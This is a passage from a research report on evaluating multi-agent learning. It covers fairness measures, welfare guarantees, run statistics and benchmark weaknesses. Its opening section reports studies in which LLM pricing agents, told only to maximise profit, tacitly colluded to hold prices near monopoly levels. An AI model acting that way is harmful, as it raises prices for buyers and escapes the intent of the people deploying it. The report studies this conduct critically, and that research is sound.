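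Language models can reach high prices without a contract. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. They instructed each agent to maximise long-run profit and did not suggest colluding. The agents saw each other's past prices but had no other way to communicate. For two sellers in this market, Lee puts the competitive price at about 1.47 and the monopoly price at about 1.93. With one prompt, the agents' profits came close to the monopoly level. With a second prompt, which included a reminder that lower prices usually sell more, the agents still charged 1.69 on average. In February 2026, GPT-5.2 agents with the first prompt averaged 1.79.

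The agents seem to set high prices partly to avoid price wars. Fish and colleagues went back to earlier points in their runs and replaced an agent's written plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices.

How robust this behaviour is depends on the market and the model. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) found that two patient agents based on DeepSeek-R1 charged 22 per cent more than the competitive price. The markup fell to 10 per cent if one agent considered only the short run, and to 7 per cent if one had less data about its rival. It was 36 per cent with three sellers but 3 per cent with five. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one hardly changed the markup.

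Lee's results are less reassuring about whether having more sellers or a mix of models prevents collusion. When four sellers all used the same model, Claude agents captured 79 per cent of the possible gain from collusion, Gemini agents 72 per cent and DeepSeek agents 24 per cent. GPT agents captured none, because their prices drifted above the monopoly level. All the agents used the companies' cheapest models with minimal reasoning. Markets with a mix of models were not significantly less collusive overall, although the market with one seller per model was. In mixed markets, Gemini agents tended to lead prices upwards, while Claude and DeepSeek agents charged slightly less and earned more. A regulator that punished only the seller that raised the price would therefore miss those that profited most.

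The way a company sets up its agent also affects prices. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied a market in which the cheapest seller gets all the buyers. Agents that set a price every round and saw the full history, including their rivals' prices, kept prices high. Agents that saw summaries of their own results and updated their pricing only every 25 rounds moved close to the competitive price. When the team changed one feature at a time in a related market, hiding the rival's price and summarising the history lowered prices the most.

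An agent has low swap regret if it could not have earned much more by consistently replacing one of its actions with another, such as charging 4 every time it charged 5. Bichler and colleagues cite a proof that if sellers in their market have no swap regret, each earns at most the profit from pricing one step above cost. That limit protects buyers somewhat by keeping the sellers' welfare low. The weaker no-regret property used earlier in this report allows higher prices.

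Lee also cites evidence from real markets, though it concerns older pricing software and not language models. Assad and others (2024) studied German petrol stations and found that where two stations competed locally, margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had.

### How the total is shared

Even if the game includes everyone it affects, high total welfare can leave some people with very little. Suppose a group of agents can carry out one of three plans that affect three people.

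| Plan | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Sum | Worst-off | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 | 1 | 19 | 1 | 80 |
| B | 8 | 6 | 4 | 18 | 4 | 192 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 5 | 125 |

Plan A has the highest sum of returns, and plan C has the highest return for the worst-off person. Plan B is best under proportional fairness, which maximises the sum of the logarithms of the returns. This gives the same ranking as the product of the returns (the Nash welfare mentioned earlier). The criterion depends on percentage changes in returns. Moving from B to A would raise person 1's return by 25 per cent and person 2's by 33 per cent, but would reduce person 3's by 75 per cent.

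Zimmer, Glanois and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, require three properties of a fair measure. First, the measure must not depend on who gets which return. Second, it must rise if some people gain and nobody loses. Third, it must rise if a better-off person gives part of their return to a worse-off one without their positions reversing. The sum of returns lacks the third property, because such a transfer leaves it unchanged. The worst-off person's return lacks the second, because it ignores gains to everybody else. The sum of logarithms has all three when returns are positive. Similarly, according to *Multi-User Dueling Bandits* (2026), Mandal and Gan showed in 2022 that Nash welfare is the only common fairness objective that satisfies all their axioms for multi-agent learning.

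Zimmer and colleagues also apply these tests to users instead of agents. A single traffic light may serve thousands of drivers, so all the traffic lights in a city could receive equal returns and still treat some drivers unfairly.

Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov Games*, build proportional fairness into each agent's goal. In their fair Markov game, agent i maximises

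$$J_i=\log U_i+\alpha\sum_{j\ne i}\log U_j,$$

where α is how much it cares about the others. At α = 1, all agents have the same goal. Logarithms require positive returns, so take the usual prisoner's dilemma and add 1 to every payoff. Mutual cooperation then pays 4 each, mutual defection pays 2 each, and a lone defector gets 6 while its partner gets 1. By Xu and colleagues' formula, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium once α reaches about 0.29. But mutual defection also remains an equilibrium until α exceeds about 0.63, so learners could still end up there.

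Xu and colleagues tested the idea in Cleanup, the apple-harvesting game from the previous section. Seven agents trained at α = 1 collected about 120 apples per episode. Agents trained to maximise the sum collected about 40, and two of them ate nearly all of those. Their Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone gets the same amount, was close to 0.8.

This result shows that the sum was harder to learn from. It doesn't show that the sum is a bad measure, since 120 apples is also the better outcome by the sum. The fair objective divides each agent's learning signal by that agent's expected return, so improvements for agents with few apples count for more. The experiment used one environment with plentiful apples, and Xu and colleagues say they have no proof of convergence or monotonic improvement.

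Other work, such as *AdaFair-MARL* (2025), keeps the shared reward and adds fairness as a constraint. *Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits* (2026) proves optimal regret guarantees for Nash welfare with a single learner, but lists the case of several agents as an open problem.

### Adding up different people's rewards

All these measures depend on how we compare one person's reward with another's. Suppose we record person 3's rewards in a unit ten times smaller, so that 1, 4 and 5 become 10, 40 and 50. Nothing has changed for anyone, but plan C now has the highest sum and plan A is now best by the worst-off criterion. Plan B still has the highest product, but the product depends on where we set zero. If we instead add 10 to person 3's original reward under every plan, plan A has the highest product, while the ranking by sum stays the same. So we need a common unit to use the sum, and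 an agreed zero to use the product, such as what each person would have without the agents.

A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi is the best-known argument for using a sum. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) relies on it. If a group's preferences over risky prospects satisfy the usual axioms of rational choice, and the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, its preferences must follow a weighted sum of the members' utilities. The theorem does not provide the weights, which must convert one person's unit of utility into another's.

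Nash welfare is not a weighted sum, so it has to violate one of these conditions. Suppose two people want a prize worth 1 to each, but only one can have it. Giving it to either person makes the product of their returns 0, while a coin toss gives each an expected return of 0.5 and a product of 0.25. Nash welfare therefore ranks the coin toss above both of its possible outcomes, even though it ranks those outcomes equally, which the axioms forbid. Many people would consider this preference for the coin toss a point in favour of Nash welfare.

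Wojtowicz and colleagues study how to combine many people's preferences into one AI model. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features of the model's answers, and that the designer knows which questions the model will face. Finding the model with the highest weighted welfare is then a linear optimisation problem. The designer can also require everyone's welfare to stay at or above a floor. The optimal model is then the same as if the designer had given extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below the floor. Setting the floor as high as possible protects the worst-off person.

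They applied this to data from 2,387 people who had compared language models' answers. When the model maximised total welfare, some people were worse off than if it had chosen between answers at random. The same was true of the standard training method, which pools everyone's feedback. Floors prevented this, but average welfare fell as the floor rose, because protecting a few people reduced everyone else's welfare.

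People may also exaggerate their preferences to get more weight. Answering each question as a randomly chosen person would want removes this incentive, but it ignores how much people care. If 99 people prefer one answer by 1 point each and the last person prefers the other by 1,000 points, this rule gives the majority's answer 99 per cent of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the welfare it produces can be an arbitrarily small fraction of the optimum, though the loss was limited in their data. They leave open who should choose the weights and floors.

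### What a welfare guarantee has to specify

Suppose a vendor promises that a hundred warehouse robots will learn to achieve at least 70 per cent of the best possible welfare. The promise has to state whose welfare counts, which might be the owner's alone or might include that of workers, customers and people who live along the delivery routes. It also has to state how each person's welfare is measured, since a count of completed orders leaves out injuries and night shifts. Finally, it has to specify how these measures are combined, including any weights and minimum levels, and what counts as zero on the scale. If the reward includes only completed orders, the robots could meet the 70 per cent target by driving too fast for anyone to work safely beside them.

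## What would count as adequate evidence?

Suppose the vendor of the warehouse robots has specified whose welfare counts and how to measure it. The buyer still needs grounds for believing that the robots will learn to reach 70 per cent of the best possible welfare. A convincing case would have five parts:

1. a stated welfare measure, and a baseline to compare the result with
2. a theorem that promises a named kind of result, such as monotonic improvement or a fraction of the best welfare
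3. a check of whether the deployed system meets each of the theorem's assumptions
4. measurements to cover the assumptions that it doesn't meet
5. monitoring after deployment, since any of this can stop being true

The vendor should fix the measure and the baseline before seeing any results, because there are many to choose from. Du and colleagues found that studies of agents with differing rewards nearly all report the total return but otherwise use different measures. Many of these fit only one task, such as the amount of waste cleared from a river. Two more general measures are equality, which is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, and sustainability, which is the average time step at which agents receive their rewards. If one group strips an orchard of 100 apples in 100 steps and another picks 100 apples evenly over 1,000 steps, their total returns are equal, but their sustainability scores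 are about 50 and 500.

### From the theorem to the system

Describing a system formally does not prove how it will behave. Qiu, Xu and Yue (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning-Augmented LLM Agents for Collaborative Decision Making and Performance Optimization*, describe their team of language models as a Dec-POMDP, but they prove nothing about what the team will learn. They instead measured its performance on coding tests, where the team passed 74.6 per cent and a single model passed 61.3 per cent.

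If the vendor does have a theorem, a proof checker, which is a program that verifies every step of a formal proof, can help confirm it. The checker can confirm that the robots' return never falls if they all see the full state, share a reward and run the same learning rule, but not that the robots in this warehouse see the full state. The check also doesn't establish whether the theorem is useful to the buyer. The welfare bound for the prisoner's dilemma would pass the check, though even agents that learn nothing meet it.

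Somebody therefore has to compare the theorem's assumptions with the real system, one by one.

| Assumption | How to check it | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| All agents share one reward | Read the reward code | Whether the reward reflects what people want |
| All agents run the same learning rule | Compare software versions and settings | A supplier's later update |
| Every agent sees the full state | Look for situations that give a robot the same readings but call for different actions | Situations that nobody tried |
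| Agents know the exact value of each action | Compare their estimates with long simulated runs | Errors in rarely visited states |
| The game has a potential | Add up the agents' gains around cycles of policy changes | Cycles outside the sample |

The last check follows from the definition of a potential. Suppose robot 1 changes its policy, then robot 2 does, then robot 1 changes back, and finally robot 2 does too. The potential ends where it started, so the gains to the robot that moves at each step must add up to zero. In the corridor, starting with both robots at the side, the gains are +1, −2, +2 and −1, so the game passes. Even a thousand cycles that add up to zero would not prove that the game has a potential, because a single other cycle with a nonzero total would prove that it has none.

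Some assumptions will fail. For example, no neural network estimates the value of every action exactly. When an assumption fails, the theorem no longer supports the claim, and the evidence has to come from measurements. The claim may still be true. Independent policy gradient, for instance, reached an equilibrium with steps thousands of times larger than its theorem allows.

### Four measurements

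The *planner gap* is the difference between the return a central planner would get by directing all the agents and the return the agents achieve on their own. The *deviation gain* is the most that any agent could gain by changing only its own policy. These two measures can differ widely. In the two-action game, both agents earn 2 at (a,a), 1 at (b,b) and 0 at a mismatch. At (b,b) the deviation gain is zero, because an agent that switches alone earns 0 instead of 1, but a planner could double both agents' returns by moving them to (a,a).

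| Joint policy | Average reward | Planner gap | Deviation gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both play a | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Both play b | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Each plays a one third of the time | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0 |
| Each tosses a coin | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.25 |

Garrido-Merchán recommends the planner gap for detecting agents that have settled on a bad equilibrium. The deviation gain cannot detect this, because it is zero in both the best and worst rows of the table.

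But the planner gap doesn't show why a team falls short, and some gaps are unavoidable. With a large penalty for splitting up, the two robots with unreliable sensors always fall at least 6 short of a planner who reads both sensors. That shortfall of 6 is the value of sharing information, so more training won't remove it. In large tasks, nobody can compute the planner's best return, so researchers train a single controller for all agents and use its return instead. A gap of zero then shows only that the team matched that controller, which may itself be far from optimal.

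To measure the deviation gain, a tester freezes all agents but one, trains that one to do as well as it can, and repeats this for each agent. Garrido-Merchán's version for Nash equilibria, called NashConv, adds up the agents' gains instead of taking the largest. For no-regret learners, the equivalent measurement is each agent's average regret.

A large deviation gain proves that the agents are not at an equilibrium. A small one is weaker evidence that they are at one, because the tester's training may have missed a better policy. Deviation gain does not measure welfare. In the corridor, it is 1 at the best outcome, where both robots keep to the side. That gain matters if the robots have different owners, because someone may retrain a robot to take the middle, but it hardly matters if one company owns them all and has stopped their training.

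The third measurement is performance with unseen partners. Its simplest form is cross-play, which pairs agents from different training runs. In the two-action game, where 2/9 of random starts end at (b,b), the average reward after training is 1.78. If a tester pairs agent 1 from one run with agent 2 from another, both play a with probability 49/81 and both play b with probability 4/81. They mismatch in the other 28/81 of pairings, and the average reward falls to 1.26. Ordinary tests cannot detect this drop because they pair agents from the same run, which always match.

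Cross-play is still a mild test because all the partners come from the same training method. Garrido-Merchán therefore lists a separate measure for robustness, the return with a held-out group of partners. This measure covers only the partners in that group. Poor cross-play results also do no harm if a team's members will only work with each other.

### How many runs are enough?

The fourth measurement is the spread of results across starting points, which requires training the system many times. Suppose a developer trains agents on the two-action game from random starts and counts (b,b) as a failure. The chance that all of n runs succeed is (7/9)ⁿ. If the developer doesn't know the true failure rate and sees n successes, the highest rate still compatible with them at 95 per cent confidence is

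$$f=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Training runs | Chance that all succeed when 2/9 of starts fail | Failure rate still possible after only successes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 47% | 63% |
| 5 | 28% | 45% |
| 10 | 8% | 26% |
| 12 | 4.9% | 22% |
| 20 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 59 | Below 0.001% | 5% |

A developer who does five runs has more than a one in four chance of never seeing a failure that affects more than a fifth of starts. It takes 12 runs to reduce that chance to below 5 per cent. Even 20 successes in 20 runs are consistent with a failure rate of about 14 per cent. To rule out a rate of 1 per cent, the developer would need 299 successes in a row.

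These figures apply to training runs. Testing one trained team a thousand times gives a precise estimate of that team's performance, but no information about where the next training run will end. The figures also hold only if the starting policies in the test runs resemble the real ones. If the warehouse robots will start from an engineer's existing policy, runs from random starts don't measure how training from that policy will turn out.

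Even a single trained system's score can be hard to measure reliably. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (2026) audits a cyber-defence benchmark in which the same command, run twice with the same random seeds, gave scores of −196.5 and −181. The seeds fixed the environment's random choices but not the policy's. Another trained policy scored −187 when it sampled its actions and −552 when it always took the most likely one.

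Comparisons between methods are also unreliable when they rest on few runs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites a study by Agarwal and others of single agents playing Atari games. With five runs per game, simply comparing the scores made a useless change look like an improvement more than half the time. Several widely cited improvements vanished or reversed once Agarwal and others accounted for uncertainty.

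Agarwal and others recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarter of the runs before averaging. This makes comparisons between methods more stable, but it can hide the failures that matter for a guarantee. If two of nine runs end at (b,b), the interquartile mean drops both and is 2, the best possible reward, while the ordinary mean is 1.78.

### After deployment

All these measurements describe the system during the test. Later, a supplier may update some of the robots, customers may change what they order, and people may adapt to the robots. Monitoring welfare detects such changes, but slowly. Suppose the standard deviation of the warehouse's daily welfare is 10 per cent of the average. The operator then needs about 25 days of data to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 5 per cent drop, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. For a 2 per cent drop, it needs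 about 155 days.

Monitoring the assumptions is often faster. A log of software versions shows on the same day that one supplier's robots no longer run the same learning rule. The operator should also track shared resources that current welfare doesn't reflect. In the case of the language-model households, an operator who watched only the electricity supply would have noticed the damage late, while the households' falling reserve would have given an earlier warning.

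An alarm is useful only if the operator can act on it, for example by restoring an earlier policy. Old test results count for less after any substantial update, and the previous version's 20 successful runs provide little evidence about the new one.

### Benchmark practice

Most published evidence about cooperative learning comes from benchmarks, and the field's usual practices fall well short of this standard. *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 75 papers published between 2016 and 2022. A third of them gave no measure of uncertainty. Papers also reported very different results for the same method, QMIX, on the same StarCraft map, even with the same game version and training time.

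The choice of maps can also change which algorithm appears better. Gorsane and colleagues reanalysed an earlier comparison on 14 StarCraft maps, in which QMIX beat VDN. When they kept only two easy, two medium and two hard maps, a typical number for a paper, the difference in performance disappeared and VDN appeared to learn from less data than QMIX.

Their proposed protocol has these defaults:

- 10 independent training runs per method and task
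- 32 test episodes after every 10,000 training steps
- 320 test episodes for the best joint policy found during training
- 95 per cent confidence intervals, and publication of all raw data

This would be a large improvement, but the protocol is meant for comparing methods, not supporting guarantees. Ten runs would miss the failure in the two-action game 8 per cent of the time. Testing the best policy found during training hides any drop in return along the way, so the final score can't support a claim of monotonic improvement. The protocol also rescales returns so that the best method tested on a task gets a score of 1, however far its return is from the best achievable. It does include performance profiles, which show the share of runs that exceeded each score and would reveal the two bad runs in nine.

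Better statistics don't help if the task is too easy. In the original StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, each map always starts with the same units in the same places. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained agents that could observe only their own identity number and the current time step, so they had no information about the enemy. On several maps these agents did as well as agents with normal observations, and on all but four maps at least one such team learned a good policy. The perfect scores of HATRPO, HAPPO and MAPPO on StarCraft maps are therefore weak evidence that these methods can coordinate under uncertainty.

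Ellis and colleagues' revised benchmark draws the units and starting positions at random in every battle. Blind agents fail on all its maps. QMIX and MAPPO win some battles on maps with equal teams, but very few when 20 units face 23. These results come from only three training runs per method.

Results on the revised benchmark, which is still in use, show why a planner gap is needed. *MASTARS* (November 2026) reported a win rate of 58 per cent for the better of two sets of QMIX play on one task. It called this short of near-expert play, which it equated with a win rate close to 100 per cent. But *AIR* (2024) points out that no method can win every battle, because the random draw sometimes produces badly matched sides. This should matter most on maps with extra enemies, since teams of the same size get the same types of unit. Without an estimate of the highest achievable win rate, we cannot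 tell whether 58 per cent is close to it or far below it.

Other benchmarks have a similar weakness. In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (2026), Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues examined 37 scenarios in which agents see only part of the state. They trained pairs of teams that differed only in whether the agents had a memory. Memory reliably raised the return in 43 per cent of the scenarios. In the rest, agents could do well by reacting to what they currently saw. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025) reached a similar conclusion with fewer environments.

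Tessera and colleagues also measured how much one agent's past helps predict another's next action. It often helped little, even though the agents' simultaneous actions were coordinated. Such agents may be following a fixed convention, which can fail with a new partner.

These findings depend on the team's two standard learning methods, MAPPO and a version without the joint critic. A better learner might have benefited from memory where these did not. Still, most convergence proofs assume that agents see the full state. Tests are supposed to show what happens when they don't, and a benchmark that agents can master without memory doesn't show that.

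### Tests with unfamiliar partners

Melting Pot is the largest test of how learning agents perform with unfamiliar agents. According to Du and colleagues, its second version has more than 50 games and more than 250 scenarios, each of which pairs a game with a group of agents that were absent from the tested agents' training. In some scenarios, the tested agents are "residents", who form the majority and have to maintain cooperation when outsiders join. In others, they are "visitors", who have to adapt to the local conventions. An agent that learned to play a in the two-action game would do well as a resident, but as a visitor among agents that play b, it would earn nothing until it adapted.

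*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest at the NeurIPS 2024 conference that applied this design to language models. Agents described their actions in ordinary language in tasks such as agreeing on a pub, haggling over a price or organising workers. Contestants submitted only the code around the language model, such as its memory and instructions, so nobody could win by paying for a stronger model. They could practise on public scenarios, but the organisers ranked the entries on new ones, and the top five then played each other.

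The agents had moderate success in negotiations and did badly when they had to persuade others or enforce norms. These results come from 2024 models, so they are a poor guide to what current models can do. The test's design is more useful today than its results, because hidden scenarios prevent developers from tuning their agents to the test.

The contest has two limits as evidence about welfare. First, the organisers used Elo ratings, which rank agents against each other but don't measure how far the best one falls short. Second, they based an agent's score on how many agents in the group cooperated. This avoids comparing different people's welfare, but it works only because the organisers chose scenarios in which cooperation is good for everyone involved. An agent that would cooperate just as readily in a price cartel would not score any lower.

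*TeamBench* (2026) tests teams of language models with strictly separated roles. One experiment ran 27 team configurations on three variants of each of 25 tasks, for a total of 2,025 runs. The 75 runs per configuration are enough for a rough average but not for a claim about any single task. The benchmark's public ranking uses further variants that are kept secret. According to its documentation, new numbers in a familiar task don't stop a model from recognising what kind of task it is.

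### One claim put to the test

SAT, the 2026 method for training teams of small language models, is a good test case because the paper's title promises monotonic improvement. Xie and colleagues also provide more of the required evidence than most, including a theorem, a way to enforce its main assumption, and some measurements of how often that enforcement fails.

The paper has a clear welfare measure, the share of problems that the team solves. The baseline is less solid, because Xie and colleagues took the scores of Qwen3-32B, the larger model that their team is supposed to beat, from that model's own report, and they write that they aren't certain all outside models were graded by the same answer checker. The paper's scores for the team also conflict, as described earlier, and the abstract's average lead of 3.9 per cent doesn't match the 4.35 percentage points in the main table.

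The theorem is the right kind of result, but at the usual discount factors its bound can't guarantee any gain. The program also enforces the limit on each model's changes in most states but not all. Xie and colleagues argue that this satisfies the theorem's assumption with high probability. But the penalty in their bound depends on the largest change in any state, including those where the program doesn't enforce the limit.

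The measurements should make up for this, but they do so only partly. The team gave 64 answers to each problem from the mathematics competition, which makes the score precise for one trained team. The paper's account of its experiments doesn't include the number of independent training runs, so the result could depend on a lucky start. The low rate of violations in the first stage of training suggests that drops in the return were rare, but it doesn't show how large they were.

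The paper doesn't report a planner gap either. Its nearest comparison is with a single 8-billion-parameter model, but the team has 12 billion parameters in total. A fairer stand-in for a planner would be one 12-billion-parameter model trained on the same problems. The closest test with unseen partners swaps in a new model, but the team continues to train after the swap, so the result doesn't show how well the team works with a partner it hasn't trained with.

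Closing most of these gaps would take few resources by the standards of the field. Xie and colleagues could correct the conflicting scores and run the larger model's answers through their own checker. They could also mix members of teams from different training runs, which requires no further training once those runs exist. Testing the claim in the title would take more resources, because it would require at least a dozen training runs from different seeds, with fresh measurements of the team's return before and after every round of updates.
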